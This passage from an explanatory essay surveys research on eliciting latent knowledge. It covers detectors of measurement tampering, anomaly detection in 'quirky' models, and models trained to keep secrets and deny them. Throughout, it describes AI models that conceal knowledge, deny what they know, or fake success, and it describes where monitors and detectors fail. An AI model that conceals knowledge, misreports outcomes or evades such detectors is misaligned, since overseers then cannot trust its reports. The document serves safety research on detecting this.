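| Whether an AI in a story really makes its profit target | the bank's website, a call to the bank, and transactions | three methods beat the baselines, but remained far from perfect |
| Whether a condition in a set of editing rules applies | three features that the rule would add to a text | two methods beat the baselines, but not by enough to match training on true answers |
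| Whether a program is correct | its test results | no method beat the baselines |

For the diamond programs, no method came close to matching a detector trained on the true answers according to the paper's main results, but four did according to its summary. Either way, these programs are the least realistic of the examples, and success on them may depend on patterns in how the researchers generated them.

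The programming failures are hard to interpret too, because the models themselves had trouble predicting the test results. If a model hasn't worked out what a program does, its internal activity can't reveal the answer. Roger and colleagues also used fixed examples and did not search for cases that would fool the detectors. They recommend testing their methods against agents that have an incentive to evade detection.

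### Odd answers and planted secrets

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, looked for any unusual activity inside a model instead of signs of tampering. They trained models to answer questions correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name was Bob. A detector learned the model's activity on easy questions with Alice's name, then had to flag harder questions with Bob's.

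The detectors' examples were also ambiguous, because "uses correct reasoning" and "contains the name Alice" both fitted all of them. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each kind of behaviour and tested the detectors on names that weren't in the examples. For the detector and model they compared, this made detection worse or no better on every task except one, which suggests that the earlier detectors had relied partly on the names.

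One detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B (0.5 is again guessing). On Llama's tasks other than arithmetic, many results were close to chance. No detector worked across all the models and tasks. On Llama, the same detector did slightly better when the faulty rule gave the correct answer, so it was apparently detecting a change in how the model answered rather than whether the answer was wrong.

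In other recent experiments, researchers train a model to keep a secret and then try to recover it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), a model learned to describe a secret word without saying it. Both questioning the model and examining its internal activity could reveal the word. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) used three kinds of secret. One model replied as if the user were female, but denied knowing this when asked. In every setting, the most effective methods supplied the beginning of the model's answer and let the model finish it.

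*Seamless Deception* (2026) tests for concealment without looking for a particular secret. It has models write short stories unrelated to anything they might be hiding, and a classifier learns to distinguish stories by models trained to conceal knowledge from stories by the original models. The paper concludes that larger language models are better at concealing knowledge.

These methods could help auditors, but the SmartVault poses a different problem. Researchers who plant a secret already know the right answer, so they can tell when a method has found it. And a human simulator may give the answer a person would believe simply because that answer fitted every label in its training, without having learned to conceal anything.

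### Is the truth easier to learn?

Optimists reply that a reporter may learn to give true answers without any special method. The predictor must already represent where the diamond is, and reading this off may be simpler than working out what somebody watching a video would think. Christiano and colleagues themselves consider this plausible. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the predictor may even represent diamonds much as people do, which would keep the translation simple.

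Some evidence from Johnston and colleagues supports this. Their models often learned to answer correctly for Alice before they learned the faulty rule for Bob. The results leave out a few cases in which a model started to do worse on new questions before it had learned to treat the two names differently. But the faulty rule was sometimes right, so the correct answer fitted all of Alice's examples and some of Bob's, which would have given any learner a reason to learn it first. A faulty rule about, say, the populations of cities is also very different from a model of what people believe.

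The stories about profit targets, however, are evidence against assuming that a learner will naturally generalise to the truth. Roger and colleagues trained a detector on the activity of a model that had learned to predict measurements, using trusted stories, in which the measurements and the truth always agreed. On the other stories, the detector scored significantly below 0.5, so it tended to rank false successes above real ones.

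However, the detector may not have learned "looks successful" either. The trusted stories were simple, while many of the other stories described successful plans that involved hacking or forgery and so sounded like tampering. A detector that learned to prefer respectable-sounding plans could make the same mistakes. Like the maze agents that seemed to follow a single colour channel, the detector may have learned neither of the experimenters' two categories.

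Mistakes in the labels also reduce the advantage of a simple truth. Suppose a learner chooses the reporter with the shortest description, including any corrections needed to match the labels. If people wrongly label a proportion p of n examples, correcting the direct translator takes about

n × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

bits. For 10,000 labels with 1% mistakes, this is 808 bits, or about 100 bytes. A human simulator that predicted every mistake would need no corrections, so the translator would win only if its own description were at least that much shorter. This seems easy when the alternative is a whole model of human belief. With 100 million labels and the same error rate, though, the translator would have to be about a megabyte shorter.

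Real networks don't choose between complete descriptions in this way, and they rarely start from nothing. A large language model has already learned a lot about predicting what people would say from a vast amount of human writing. It may need to learn very little more to become a human simulator, even if describing one from scratch would take far longer than describing a translator. None of these experiments measured how much each reporter adds to what the model already has, which is the comparison that matters.
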